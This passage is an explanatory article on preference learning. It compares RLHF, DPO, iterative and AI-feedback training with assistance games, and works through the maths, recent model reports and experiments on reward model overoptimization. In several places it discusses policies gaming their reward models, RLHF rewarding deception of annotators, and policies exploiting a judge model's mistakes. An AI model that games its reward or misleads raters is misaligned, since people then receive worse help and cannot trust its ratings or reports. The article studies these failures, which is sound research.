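# Online and iterated preference learning compared with assistance

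## Reward learning, assistance and the benefits claimed for assistance

Preference learning methods train an AI system on people's judgements of its behaviour, most often their choices between two candidate outputs. Developers use these methods to turn a language model, which by itself only continues text, into an assistant that answers questions and carries out tasks. They usually sample responses from the current model, have people compare them, update the model, and repeat the process with the updated model. This is called iterated preference learning. Online preference learning is the limiting case, in which the model is updated after every small batch of feedback.

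Researchers have described two idealised designs for making AI systems do what people want. In reward learning, a system infers from human feedback a function that scores behaviour, then trains or plans against that function. In assistance, a single policy (a rule that picks an action given what has happened so far) both learns what a person wants and acts for that person, who is present in the same environment. Rohin Shah and colleagues argued in *Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning* (2020) that assistance allows useful behaviour that reward learning rules out. Iterated preference learning falls between the two designs, since it keeps the scoring function of reward learning but developers collect more human feedback as the model changes.

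### From comparisons to a trained model

Reinforcement learning trains a policy by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible, but someone has to specify the reward, and people are bad at writing it down. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) repeats the textbook example of a vacuum robot rewarded for the act of cleaning up dirt, whose best policy is to dump the dirt out and clean it up again, indefinitely. In an interview on the podcast TalkRL, Shah said the difficulty is that a handwritten reward function fixes the right behaviour for every situation that could ever arise, and no author has checked them all. Asking a person about particular cases demands much less.

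The most common question of this kind is a pairwise comparison. Suppose a prompt x asks for a summary of an article. The model produces two summaries, y₁ and y₂, and an annotator marks the better one. To turn many such choices into scores, developers assume the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 that ties the probability of a choice to a difference in reward:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂, given x) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵗ)

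If the two summaries have equal reward, each wins half the time. A summary with a one-point lead has a 73 per cent chance of winning, and a three-point lead raises that to 95 per cent. Only differences in reward matter, so adding the same amount to every score for a prompt leaves these probabilities unchanged. The formula also treats disagreement as noise around a single scale. If 73 annotators in 100 prefer y₁, the fitted lead is one point, whether the annotators share the same preferences and sometimes make mistakes or belong to two groups that want different things.

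A reward model is a network that estimates r. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, describes the typical construction as a small network on top of the last layer of a pretrained language model. Training adjusts the model's weights to make the annotators' choices as probable as possible under the formula. The loss for each comparison is −log σ(r(x, winner) − r(x, loser)), which is small when the winner scores well above the loser and large when the loser scores higher.

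Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) then adds a second phase, in which the reward model stays fixed and the language model changes. Writing π for the policy under training and π₀ for the model it started from, the developers look for the policy that maximizes

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

The first term is the average score of the policy's responses. The second penalizes the policy for drifting from the starting model, which developers have usually already trained to imitate good answers. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy's distribution over responses has moved from the starting model's, and β sets the strength of the penalty. *Magnetic Preference Optimization* (2024) gives the standard reason for the penalty, which is to keep the policy from deviating too far from the starting model. The reward model has learned from a limited set of responses,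 and its scores are unreliable for responses very different from those.

*Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) states that the optimal policy gives each response a probability proportional to π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β). If two responses are equally likely under the starting model but one has a reward one point higher, that response becomes 2.7 times as likely as the other at β = 1, and about 22,000 times as likely at β = 0.1. A one-point error in the reward model would shift the odds by the same factor in the wrong direction.

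*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) presents the RLHF pipeline as three steps: train a model that can follow instructions, collect preferences and fit a reward model, then optimize. It also places RLHF within a larger process, in which developers now combine imitation of good answers, preference training, and reinforcement learning on tasks whose results a program can check. Some developers skip the separate reward model and train the policy directly on the comparisons, a method called direct preference optimization (DPO).

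In all of these variants, the annotator judges the model's outputs but does not take part in the interaction. The user who later prompts the model may be a different person with different preferences.

### Assistance games

Assistance puts the person inside the problem. The formal model is the assistance game, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced under the name cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL). It has these parts:

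- a set of world states s
- a set of actions aᴴ for the human and a set of actions aᴬ for the assistant
- a transition rule T(s′ | s, aᴴ, aᴬ), which gives the probability of each next state
- reward parameters θ, a hidden quantity that fixes what this particular person wants and that only the human observes
- a reward R(s, aᴴ, aᴬ; θ), which both players receive
- a starting distribution over states and reward parameters, and a discount factor γ that makes later reward count for less.

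At each step, both players act and receive the same reward, and the environment moves to its next state. Only the human's policy can depend on θ. The assistant's policy depends on the entire history of states and actions so far, because any part of it may be evidence about θ. The aim is to maximize the expected discounted sum of the shared reward. The parameters θ can encode almost anything. For a programming task, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) suggest in *AssistanceZero* that they could encode a set of test cases the finished program should pass.

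In an example game from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a human and a robot make paperclips and staples. A paperclip is worth θ to the human and a staple is worth 1 − θ, with θ between 0 and 1. The human first makes any two items, and the robot then makes either 90 items of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose that every value of θ is equally likely at the outset, and that the human makes two staples exactly when θ is below 1/3. When the robot sees two staples, its belief, meaning its probability distribution over θ, narrows to the range from 0 to 1/3, with a mean of 1/6. Ninety staples now have an expected worth of 75, compared with 50 for the even mix and 15 for ninety paperclips, so the robot makes staples.

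Because both players share the same reward, the human has a reason to teach the robot. Suppose θ is 0.49, so that a paperclip is worth 0.49 to the human and a staple 0.51. A human who ignored the robot would make two staples, worth 1.02, rather than one of each, worth 1. But two staples would lead the robot to make ninety more, worth 45.9, while one of each would lead it to make fifty of each, worth 50. By making one of each, the human loses 0.02 at first and gains 4.1 from what the robot makes. In a simulated navigation task from the same paper, with 500 random settings of the reward parameters, the robot estimated the reward better from demonstrations chosen to be instructive than from those of an expert who simply did the task well.

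Shah and colleagues take the human's policy as given, which makes the model easier to handle. The game can then be converted in four steps into a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a decision problem with one decision-maker who cannot see the whole state.

1. Let the state be the pair (s, θ). The assistant sees s but never θ, which stays constant throughout.
2. Fold the human into the environment. The human's policy gives the probability of each action aᴴ for each s and θ. Averaging T over those actions yields a transition rule that depends only on s, θ and the assistant's own action.
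3. Average the reward over the human's actions in the same way. It is now an ordinary function of the enlarged state and the assistant's action.
4. Let the human's latest action be part of what the assistant observes. After each one, Bayes' rule multiplies the old belief in every θ by the probability that a person with that θ would have acted so, and rescales the result to sum to one.

An optimal assistant needs only the current state and the belief. Asking the human a question is now an action like any other. It takes time and returns an observation, and the optimal policy includes it exactly when the answer will raise later reward by enough to justify that time. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) applies the same approach to chatbots, treating the user as the environment's transition function because the user's reply determines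 what the assistant faces next.

Solving a POMDP is much harder than writing one down, because the assistant has to keep a probability for every θ a person might have and plan over all the ways those probabilities could change. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, still describe exact solutions as intractable in general, but offer a fast one for a special class of games in which a single human action can reveal the goal. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) gives efficient algorithms for a repeated version, with performance guaranteed relative to a fixed fraction of the reward the best pair of policies would get.

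Reward learning is a restricted form of assistance in which the game has two phases. The human communicates only in the first, and the assistant acts alone in the second. The office-supplies game has this structure. No further evidence can arrive in the second phase, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that the assistant then does best by acting as if θ equalled the mean of its belief. The benefits of assistance come from removing the restriction, so that learning and acting can influence each other.

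### Four claimed benefits

Shah and colleagues name three benefits, and Shah explained each of them on TalkRL with a household robot.

In the first example, a robot has to bake a pie for Alice, who is at the office and cannot be reached. It does not know whether she wants apple, blueberry or cherry, and a guess would probably be wrong. All three pies use the same crust, so an assistive robot can plan to make the crust, ask Alice about the filling when she comes home, and finish the pie based on her answer. A reward learner cannot form this plan because separate modules handle asking and baking, and the baking module has no action for asking. It has to wait for her answer before it starts baking, or start with a guess.

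Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli (2022), in *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization*, prove a theorem that supports this benefit in a simplified game, where the assistant learns nothing about the reward until a random moment when the human reveals all of it. They show that the value of the assistant's early behaviour is the sum of two terms. The first is the reward it can expect before that moment, averaged over everything the human might want. The second is its ability, at that moment, to do well on whatever the human turns out to want. They give the example of an empty restaurant that prepares for a range of possible orders. The pie crust is worth making early because of the second term. The gain depends on timing, because if Alice is in the kitchen, the robot can ask at once and a reward learner does just as well.

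The next benefit of assistance is that the robot can choose questions that are likely to be relevant. A reward learner that picks questions to reduce its uncertainty about θ is doing active learning. Shah imagines such a robot on its first day. It sensibly asks when Alice likes to have dinner, but later asks what colour she would paint her house, and then where she would prefer to hide if aliens came from Mars. Every one of these questions is informative about her reward parameters. A person would not ask the last one because the situation will almost certainly never come up, but a reward learner makes such predictions in the module that acts, which is separate from the one that chooses questions. An assistive robot can put off the question about aliens until there is some sign of them. Designers could give a reward learner a list of reasonable topics, but they would then be judging relevance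 in advance and for all users alike.

Shah's remaining benefit is that an assistive robot can learn from a person's actions and help within the same episode (one complete interaction), without asking questions. For example, a robot is clearing dirty dishes when Alice starts to collect ingredients. It infers from what she takes out that she is baking, and fetches the mixing bowl and the egg beater. A reward learner could acquire the same knowledge by watching Alice make an entire cake, but it wouldn't help until the next episode.

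This benefit depends heavily on the human model, the assumption about how a person's behaviour reflects what they want. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac show how a plausible assumption can fail. In their example, a human and a robot stack blocks into one of two shapes, and the robot assumes that the human acts as though working alone. The human's best move is the only good move for the shape the human wants, but it is also one of two good moves for the other shape, so seeing it only doubles the odds in favour of the right shape. A robot that initially gives the right shape a 30 per cent probability raises this to 46 per cent and still builds the wrong one. No move open to the human can prevent this, however rational the robot assumes the human to be. They propose instead a robot that interprets each move as chosen partly to inform it.

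Later authors have added a fourth benefit, which is that assistance does not directly reward deception. Under RLHF, a response scores well if it resembles responses that annotators approved, and annotators sometimes approve of unhelpful answers. Laidlaw and colleagues point out that this rewards deception. In an assistance game, the reward depends on θ and on what happens in the world, so misleading the human does not in itself increase the reward. Laidlaw and colleagues give the example of a coding assistant whose score depends on test cases that the user cannot see. This assistant has an incentive to find a bug even if the user would never have noticed it.

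The fourth claim is the hardest to apply to real people. In a simulation, the designer draws θ and can compute the true reward. Nobody can compute it for a real user, so the designer has to rely on simulated users and goals that resemble the real ones. For chat assistants, Laidlaw and colleagues propose that a second language model, given the task description, judge whether the conversation achieved the task. They expect an assistant that fooled the simulated user to still get a low reward from the judge. However, the judge's verdict would itself be a rating, and a policy could learn to exploit the judge's mistakes.

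All four claims describe optimal policies. Shah said on the podcast that the 2020 paper compares mathematically optimal agents and does not address how to obtain them. Comparing iterated preference learning with assistance therefore compares a method in daily use with an ideal that is mostly computationally intractable. If iterated preference learning falls short of that ideal, that alone does not show that another practical method would do better.

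Training a system on comparisons does not determine whether it will behave like a reward learning system or an assistance system. Shah distinguishes how developers train a system from what it does once trained, and holds that learning from human feedback can produce either kind of behavior. A chatbot trained on annotators' choices might still ask a user which pie filling to use and start on the crust while waiting for an answer, depending on what the annotators saw and preferred.

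An obvious fix for a reward learner is to let it go back to the human for more feedback. Interactive reward learning does this by alternating fixed periods of learning and acting, while keeping the two modules separate. Iterated preference learning is similar but works on a larger scale. One of its rounds normally covers many episodes with many users, whereas the pie, aliens and mixing bowl examples each involve one person and one episode. The question is how far repeated rounds of feedback can still produce assistants that plan around answers they do not yet have, ask only questions whose answers will matter, learn from what a person is doing, and gain nothing from a good rating for a bad result.

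## How feedback is collected in rounds

Researchers use the word "online" for four different properties of preference learning, and a method can have some of them without the others:

- The responses are new, because the developer samples them from the current policy.
- The human labels are new, because people keep judging responses as training goes on.
- The updates are frequent, with a change to the policy after every small batch of feedback.
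- The learning continues after deployment, so that the model changes in response to the people it serves.

In *Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback*, Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2024) call learning online if the responses come from the current policy and the feedback arrives during training. A person, a reward model or another language model can supply that feedback. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) use "online" for a process that collects new human labels about once a week, and note that this is not the conventional meaning. In *RLHF Workflow*, Dong, Xiong and colleagues (2024) use it to mean deploying intermediate models and asking people about their responses, although their own experiments use a reward model instead of people.

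| Method | Responses from the current policy | New human labels | Updates after each small batch | Learning after deployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF with one fixed reward model | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| DPO on a fixed dataset | No | No | Yes, but from old comparisons | No |
| Iterated RLHF of Bai and colleagues | Yes | Yes, about weekly | Yes, from the reward model's scores | No |
| Iterative DPO of Dong and colleagues | Yes, resampled each round | No | No, three large rounds | No |
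| Online AI feedback of Guo and colleagues | Yes | No | Yes | No |

The last column is empty partly because of the amount of feedback needed. It took Guo and colleagues about 256,000 samples to visibly change their model's behaviour, far more than one user could label.

### Iterated RLHF with human raters

Basic RLHF collects human comparisons once, before reinforcement learning starts. Bai and colleagues, at the AI company Anthropic, kept collecting them after it started. Their crowdworkers held text conversations with 52-billion-parameter models. At each turn, the worker saw two candidate responses, chose the more helpful and honest one, and continued the conversation from there. A typical conversation produced about four comparisons.

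The researchers started with 44,000 helpfulness comparisons from a model that had not yet had any RLHF. They added 52,000 from a setup in which a reward model picked the best of several samples, usually 16, before the worker saw anything. Then the rounds began:

1. Train the best policy possible against the latest reward model.
2. Put this policy into the chat interface and collect new comparisons from the crowdworkers.
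3. Mix the new comparisons with all the earlier ones and train a new reward model on the mixture.
4. Train a new policy against the new reward model, and go back to step 2.

Collecting feedback in rounds added 22,000 comparisons over about five weeks. Bai and colleagues had noticed that their reward models were less reliable at high scores, which they attributed to a lack of data there. A policy trained to score well produces the high-scoring responses that were missing.

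Reinforcement learning narrows the range of a policy's responses, and if both candidates are nearly identical, the worker's choice between them carries little information. The researchers partly dealt with this by deploying several snapshots at once, from different points in training and different rounds. The same comparisons let them check whether later snapshots were better than earlier ones. Dong and colleagues report that Meta's Llama 2 developers addressed the same problem by varying the sampling temperature, which controls how random the responses are.

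The KL penalty had very little effect in this process. Bai and colleagues set its strength to 0.001, and the divergence usually stayed below 100, so the penalty usually lowered the policy's reward by less than 0.1 points. They suspected it might be unnecessary. In effect, they relied more on new comparisons than on the penalty to keep the reward model accurate for the policy's current responses.

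These crowdworkers were more like users than most annotators are, because they made the requests themselves and their choices determined how the conversation continued. But the policy did not learn during the conversation. A worker's choice could change it only after the researchers had pooled that choice with everyone else's and trained the next reward model and policy. The data also came largely from a few people, with about 20 workers supplying about 80 per cent of it at an early stage. Crowdworkers agreed with Anthropic's researchers on only about 63 per cent of comparisons.

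### Deriving the DPO loss

Every round of iterated RLHF requires training two networks, one of them by reinforcement learning, which is expensive and often unstable. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed how to pursue the same objective without a separate reward model. Their derivation starts from the RLHF objective for a single prompt x. Since the KL divergence is an average of log ratios, the objective is

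E[r(x, y) − β log(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x))]

where the average is over responses y from the policy π. The optimal policy already described, with its rescaling factor written out, is

π\*(y|x) = π₀(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) is the sum of π₀(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) over all possible responses, which makes the probabilities add up to one. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward in terms of this policy:

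r(x, y) = β log(π\*(y|x) / π₀(y|x)) + β log Z(x)

Substituting this into the objective turns it into

β log Z(x) − β · KL(π ‖ π\*)

The first term does not depend on π. The divergence in the second term is never negative and is zero only when the two policies are the same, so π\* is optimal.

Nobody can compute Z(x), because it is a sum over every text the model could produce. But the Bradley-Terry formula needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, and there Z(x) cancels:

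r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) = β log(π\*(y₁|x) / π₀(y₁|x)) − β log(π\*(y₂|x) / π₀(y₂|x))

The final step is to put the policy under training, π, in the place of π\* and make the annotators' choices as probable as possible. This gives the DPO loss for one comparison:

−log σ(β log(π(winner|x) / π₀(winner|x)) − β log(π(loser|x) / π₀(loser|x)))

The direct preference optimization (DPO) loss has the same form as the loss for a reward model, with β log(π/π₀) as the reward. At the start of training π equals π₀, so both responses have a reward of zero and each has a predicted 50 per cent chance of being preferred.

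Each update raises the winner's probability and lowers the loser's. The update is larger when the current ranking is more wrong. A comparison gets a weight of 0.95 if the loser is ahead by three points, and 0.05 if the winner is ahead by the same amount. Rafailov and colleagues found that a simpler version without these weights could make the model degenerate.

DPO is still a form of reward learning. The log ratio between the trained policy and the starting model gives every response a score, and Rafailov and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, such scores can express any reward function up to a term that depends only on the prompt. A response's score is the same for all users, and the loss contains no equivalent of the reward parameters θ in an assistance game.

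### Why DPO on a fixed dataset is not online

In Rafailov and colleagues' procedure, the developer samples pairs of responses from the starting model, has people label them, and then minimizes the loss without sampling any more responses. They present this as an advantage because sampling during training takes a lot of computation. They add that, in practice, developers would like to reuse public datasets, whose responses may come from other models.

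The loss contains only the probabilities of responses in the dataset. Training also changes the probabilities of all other responses, since the same weights produce them, but no comparison corrects those changes. Suppose the policy starts opening every answer with a long compliment, which no response in the dataset does. Annotators have had no chance to reject this habit, and they won't get one if training only repeats the same data.

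Guo and colleagues distinguish two gaps between the dataset and the policy. The first exists from the start if another model wrote the responses. In their example, OpenAI's GPT-2 Large gives much lower probability to responses from Google's PaLM 2-S than to its own. The second opens during training, even if the starting model wrote the responses, because the policy moves away from that model.

The policy can move far from the starting model during training. Dong and colleagues cite RLHF runs by Bai and colleagues in which the average ratio between the trained policy's probability for a response and the starting model's exceeded e²⁵, or about 70 billion. The ratio can get this large because a response's probability is the product of the probabilities of all its tokens (words or pieces of words). For a response of 250 tokens, raising each token's probability by about 10 per cent is enough.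 Even so, a dataset sampled from the starting model will contain hardly any of the responses that such a policy typically gives.

### Iterative DPO

The iterative version closes the second gap at intervals by applying the DPO loss in each round to newly labelled responses from the current policy. *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (Xiong, Dong and colleagues, 2023) derives a version of this method from a theoretical analysis of three settings. The offline setting uses a fixed dataset, the online setting lets the learner request new comparisons, and the hybrid setting starts with a fixed dataset and adds to it.

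Dong and colleagues later published a full recipe and applied it to a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters. Each of its three rounds uses 20,000 new prompts. The current policy generates eight or sixteen responses to each prompt (the paper gives different numbers in two passages), half of them at a higher temperature for variety. A reward model ranks the responses, and the best and worst become a new pair. The developer adds the new pairs to those from earlier rounds and runs DPO on the collection.

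Developers must decide how much to carry over from one round to the next. Bai and colleagues trained a new policy from the starting model each time. Dong and colleagues continued from the latest policy, which halved the training time without noticeably hurting performance. They also kept the original model as the reference π₀ throughout. *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, a 2026 study of repeated fine-tuning, instead uses the model at the start of each cycle as that cycle's reference.

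The choice of reference matters because resetting it weakens the KL penalty over time. If the reward stays the same and every round reaches its optimum, each round multiplies a response's probability by exp(r/β), before rescaling. Three rounds at β = 0.1 then have the same effect as one round at β = 0.033. If one response's reward is one point higher than another's, its odds relative to the other rise about 22,000-fold in one round and about ten-trillion-fold in three. With a fixed reference, the penalty always measures divergence from the original model.

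Old comparisons can also lose relevance as the policy changes. *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences* (2026), which studies a relative of DPO called Direct Nash Optimization, limits reuse in each round to 30 per cent of the previous round's pairs and 15 per cent of those from the round before that. The reused pairs are not rated again. New pairs come from five responses by the current model and one reference answer. A stronger "teacher" model rates all six, and a pair enters the training data if its two ratings are at least two points apart.

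### Labels from a model

In that study and in Dong and colleagues' recipe, a model labels the responses. The reason is usually cost. Dong and colleagues call human feedback extremely expensive and say most open-source projects can't afford it, so they trained a reward model on public preference datasets and used it for all three rounds. Even with automatic labels, iterative DPO takes a lot of computation, according to *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation* (2026), because every round involves generating and annotating responses again.

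Guo and colleagues made this approach fully online. At each training step, their method samples two responses per prompt from the current policy and uses a larger language model to judge which is better. It runs the comparison twice, once with the responses in each order, and averages the results, because language models' judgments tend to be biased towards a particular position. It then immediately updates the policy with the DPO loss, in batches of 128. The policy in most of their experiments was the smallest version of PaLM 2 and the judge was the largest.

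Such rounds bring in no new information from people. The judge's label for a new response depends on its weights and instructions, which the developer fixed before the first round. In an assistance game, a belief about θ that already takes the judge into account should not change when the judge labels another thousand responses. The judge in this case agreed with human annotators on about 70 per cent of comparisons, and any consistent differences between its labels and theirs will persist across rounds.

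Both groups still report better results with rounds than with fixed datasets. The policy benefits little from what the judge has learned about people's preferences until the judge evaluates the policy's own responses. Dong and colleagues conjecture that reward models usually generalize better to new responses than policies do, but how well they generalize depends on the judge. When Guo and colleagues replaced their language-model judge with a fixed reward model, the resulting policy won fewer than 30 per cent of comparisons against the policy trained with the original judge, according to a third model, Gemini Pro.

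A developer can still add human input between rounds by changing the judge's instructions. When Guo and colleagues told their judge to prefer helpful and very short responses, the average length fell from about 120 tokens to about 40. Their new input was a line of text, which influenced the policy through many thousands of automatic labels. Human ratings of quality also fell, from 4.08 to 3.26 out of 5.

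### What developers do now

Reports on models with downloadable weights give the most detail about current practice, though companies that keep their weights private may work differently. In the 2026 reports, developers routinely sample from the current policy but rarely collect new human labels. They also combine preference training with reinforcement learning on tasks whose results can be checked, called reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards.

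*Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), a report on a model from the chip maker NVIDIA, describes three main stages of reinforcement learning. The first covers 21 environments at once, including mathematics, coding, safety and chat. The second trains the model to fix real software problems, with a reward that depends on whether the tests pass. The third is RLHF. Its reward model is a large language model that NVIDIA trained on two existing preference datasets and some human preferences collected more recently. One of the existing datasets comes from LMArena, a public site where visitors compare different chatbots' answers, so many of these labels concern other models' responses.

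The same reward model also supplies feedback throughout the first stage, so preference training and training on checkable tasks are less separate than their names suggest. In that stage, each update uses 16 responses to each of 256 prompts, and the copies of the model that generate them are at most one update behind. This is almost fully online in that the responses are new and the updates frequent, but the human judgements enter through a reward model that NVIDIA trained beforehand. The developers also steer it with written principles on topics such as safety.

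*Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) describes a similar RLHF stage, again with existing human datasets, in which the reward model compares every pair of responses to a prompt. With 16 responses, that would be 120 comparisons per prompt, too many for human annotators to handle at this scale. The stage comes after training on verifiable rewards and can undo some of it. When the developers ran RLHF both with and without the model's step-by-step reasoning, the model became so much worse at following instructions that they could not fully recover the earlier gains. They kept only the version with reasoning.

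Training on mathematics and training on chat do not always conflict. In *Where and What to Reward?* (2026), adding chat prompts to mathematics training, with one reward model scoring both, kept the gains in mathematics and added most of the gains on open-ended tasks.

Some developers collect no new human preferences. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an openly published training recipe, uses "RLHF" to mean reinforcement learning against a learned reward model, which it takes from another project. The prompts for this training are crowdworkers' requests from HH-RLHF, the dataset that Bai and colleagues released in 2022. The training does not use the crowdworkers' choices between responses.

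DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, has dropped the conventional reward model. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), simple rules and test cases score the tasks whose answers a program can check. For other tasks, the model being trained also judges responses against written criteria, and reinforcement learning improves both its judging and its answers. The report states that this needs "only a minimal set of diverse human annotations". Xiong and colleagues had already discussed an earlier method of this kind, called self-rewarding models. DeepSeek uses its method to train separate specialists for different domains, then combines them by distillation, in which one model learns to imitate the others.

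According to *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), Nemotron 3.5 Lightning, a smaller NVIDIA model, had no separate preference stage. After the initial phase, it was trained to imitate example answers and then trained with reinforcement learning on verifiable rewards. Learned preferences may still have played a role, since NVIDIA used a preference-trained reward model within the corresponding stage of Nemotron 3 Super.

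## What repeated rounds correct and where they fail

A reward model is unreliable for responses unlike those people have compared, and reinforcement learning optimizes for high scores, so the policy learns to produce responses that the reward model overrates. The main reason to collect feedback in rounds is that comparisons collected from the newly trained policy include these overrated responses.

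### How a new round corrects an error

Suppose a model can answer a prompt in three ways. Response A has a true reward of 1, B has 2, and C, which cites a nonexistent source, has 0. The starting model gives A and B 49 per cent of the time each, and C 2 per cent. Because C is so rare, the annotators compare only A with B. The reward model learns the right scores for those two but gives C a score of 4. The developers then train the policy with a KL penalty of β = 0.5.

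| Response | True reward | Score in round 1 | Share before training | Share after round 1 | Score in round 2 | Share after round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 49% | 4% | 1 | 12% |
| B | 2 | 2 | 49% | 30% | 2 | 88% |
| C | 0 | 4 | 2% | 66% | 0 | under 0.1% |

After the first round, the policy's average score has risen from 1.55 to 3.28, while its average true reward has fallen from 1.47 to 0.63.

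For the second round, the developers sample pairs of responses from the new policy. B is compared with C in 39 per cent of these pairs, up from 2 per cent under the starting model. The reward model predicts that C will win 88 per cent of these comparisons, but it wins only about 12 per cent, because its true reward is two points lower than B's and σ(−2) = 0.12. If C wins 12 of 100 comparisons, the best-fitting difference in score is ln(12/88), or −1.99, so the retrained reward model places C about two points below B. Training again from the starting model gives a policy with an average true reward of 1.88. Training against the first reward model exposed its error, so the developers did not need to know beforehand where it was.

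This correction works only if the policy still gives somewhat varied responses. After the first round, both responses are C in 44 per cent of pairs, and those pairs carry no information. With β = 0.1, the policy would give C almost every time, and the developers would have to compare it with responses from another source, such as an older version of the model.

Repeated rounds are also less likely to reveal underrated responses than overrated ones. If the reward model had scored A and C correctly but given B a score of −2, the trained policy would give B about once in 400 responses. Few new comparisons would include B, so the error could persist for many rounds.

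### Evidence from human and simulated raters

Bai and colleagues first measured how far a policy exploits its reward model, then tried to fix the problem. They split their comparisons in half, trained a reward model on each half, trained a policy against one and scored it with both. The scores agreed until about 150,000 training samples. After that, the reward model used in training gave higher scores than the other. The real errors may have been larger, since this method misses any that the two reward models share.

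They then compared two policies, using the same settings and amount of data. One relied only on the original 44,000 comparisons, and the other on about 15,000 from each of three sources: the initial model, the best-of-several sampling described earlier, and the weekly rounds. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the second policy, so the gain did not come from a larger dataset. But the weekly rounds supplied only a third of its data, and the experiment does not show how much of the gain came from them rather than from best-of-several sampling.

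Later comparisons were also harder to predict. The final reward model matched the crowdworkers' choice 74 per cent of the time on the initial model's responses, 70 per cent on the best-of-several responses and 67 per cent on those from the weekly rounds. Bai and colleagues take this as a sign that better responses are harder to tell apart.

A round of human labelling adds both new responses and new labels. Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, tested the effect of new responses alone. A "golden" preference model with 11 billion parameters stood in for human raters and labelled four existing datasets. In the offline condition, the policy was trained directly on these pairs. In the online condition, a smaller preference model was trained on the same pairs and then labelled fresh responses from the policy throughout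 training. Both conditions used identity preference optimization (IPO), a relative of DPO. The online policies generally won more comparisons against a fixed opponent at the same divergence from the starting model, and their best results were higher on all four datasets. In both conditions, performance eventually fell as training continued.

The researchers tested five explanations for the gap:

- **Coverage.** Online training might simply see a wider range of responses. They saved all the data from an online run, shuffled it and trained an offline policy on it. This policy did little better than the ordinary offline one.
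- **Quality.** The offline responses might be too poor to learn from. Training on responses from the finished online policy still gave low win rates.
- **Accuracy as a judge.** The preference models ranked pairs more accurately than the offline policies did. But offline policies that ranked pairs better did not write better responses.
- **The loss function.** With a simpler loss, which only imitates the better response in each pair, the gap remained on most of the datasets.
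- **Size.** Larger policies narrowed the gap only slowly.

The evidence against coverage is mixed. With the simpler loss, training on the shuffled data worked about as well as online training. It also came close on a dataset of chatbot comparisons, and larger policies closed much of the remaining gap on two of three tasks. Light shuffling did no harm, so the data doesn't have to match the policy exactly.

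These results also concern a different problem from the one in the example, where the reward model lacked labels for C. In the online condition, the smaller preference model received no new golden labels to correct its mistakes, and its accuracy fell as the policy moved away from the original data. The online gain came from how the policy learns. In the offline condition, the winning responses became less likely during training, because a policy can still lower the loss if the probability of the losing responses falls by a larger factor. The lost probability has to go to responses outside the dataset.

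### How often to refresh the responses

In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested how fresh responses must be to help by varying the number of training steps between updates of the model that generates them. They applied DPO to a Llama 3.1 model with 8 billion parameters. A program checked the mathematics answers, and a fixed reward model scored the chat responses. Another language model judged the final chat policies on the AlpacaEval benchmark.

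| Training | Steps between refreshes | Mathematics, per cent correct (Math500) | Chat, win rate (AlpacaEval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 47.4 | 27.3 |
| Offline DPO | Never refreshed | 53.7 | 53.2 |
| Semi-online DPO | 100 | 58.9 | Too unstable |
| Semi-online DPO | 10 | 57.2 | 81.6 |
| Semi-online DPO | 5 | Not tested | 78.7 |
| Online DPO | 1 | 58.7 | 83.1 |

Refreshing every ten steps worked about as well as refreshing at every step, and it lets developers generate many responses in parallel. Fully online learning therefore offers little over frequent rounds. However, the labels were automatic, so this result does not show how often people need to provide new ones.

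A round of human feedback can correct errors in the reward model, and it also gives the policy fresh responses to learn from. The mathematics results separate these two effects. The program that checked the answers made few mistakes, so there was little reward model error to correct, yet offline training still scored about five points lower than online training. Fresh responses therefore help the policy learn even when the score is accurate.

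In the chat experiments, the reward model's scores were inaccurate, and sampling fresh responses did not correct them. The model scored long answers higher, and the policy's answers generally grew longer during training. Training on chat alone also reduced accuracy on Math500 from 47.4 to 35.0 per cent.

### Overoptimization that survives new rounds

In reward model overoptimization, the reward model's score rises while the quality it is meant to measure falls. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) describes how, in a single round, true quality usually improves for a while, then often declines as the score continues to rise. New labels should delay the decline by making the score more accurate.

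In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) followed this process over four rounds. A reward model with 7 billion parameters supplied the preference labels in place of human raters. The policy had 410 million parameters, and the reward models trained on the simulated labels had 70 million, or 160 million in some runs. Each round added comparisons for 1,000 instructions. In the first round, true quality collapsed once the policy's KL divergence from the starting model passed about 200. By the fourth round, policies that restarted from the starting model each time kept a positive true score even at high divergence. The gap between the trained reward model's score and true quality shrank from round to round, but most methods gained little after the third. Some overoptimization remained in every design.

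This was a favourable test for repeated rounds, because the same model supplied the labels and measured success. The remaining overoptimization must therefore have come from the limits of the smaller reward models, their data and the training. A real rater's mistakes would add further error.

The results depended on what the researchers carried over between rounds:

- Pooling the comparisons from all rounds worked best. Using only the latest comparisons, or a sample of fixed size from all rounds, gave smaller gains.
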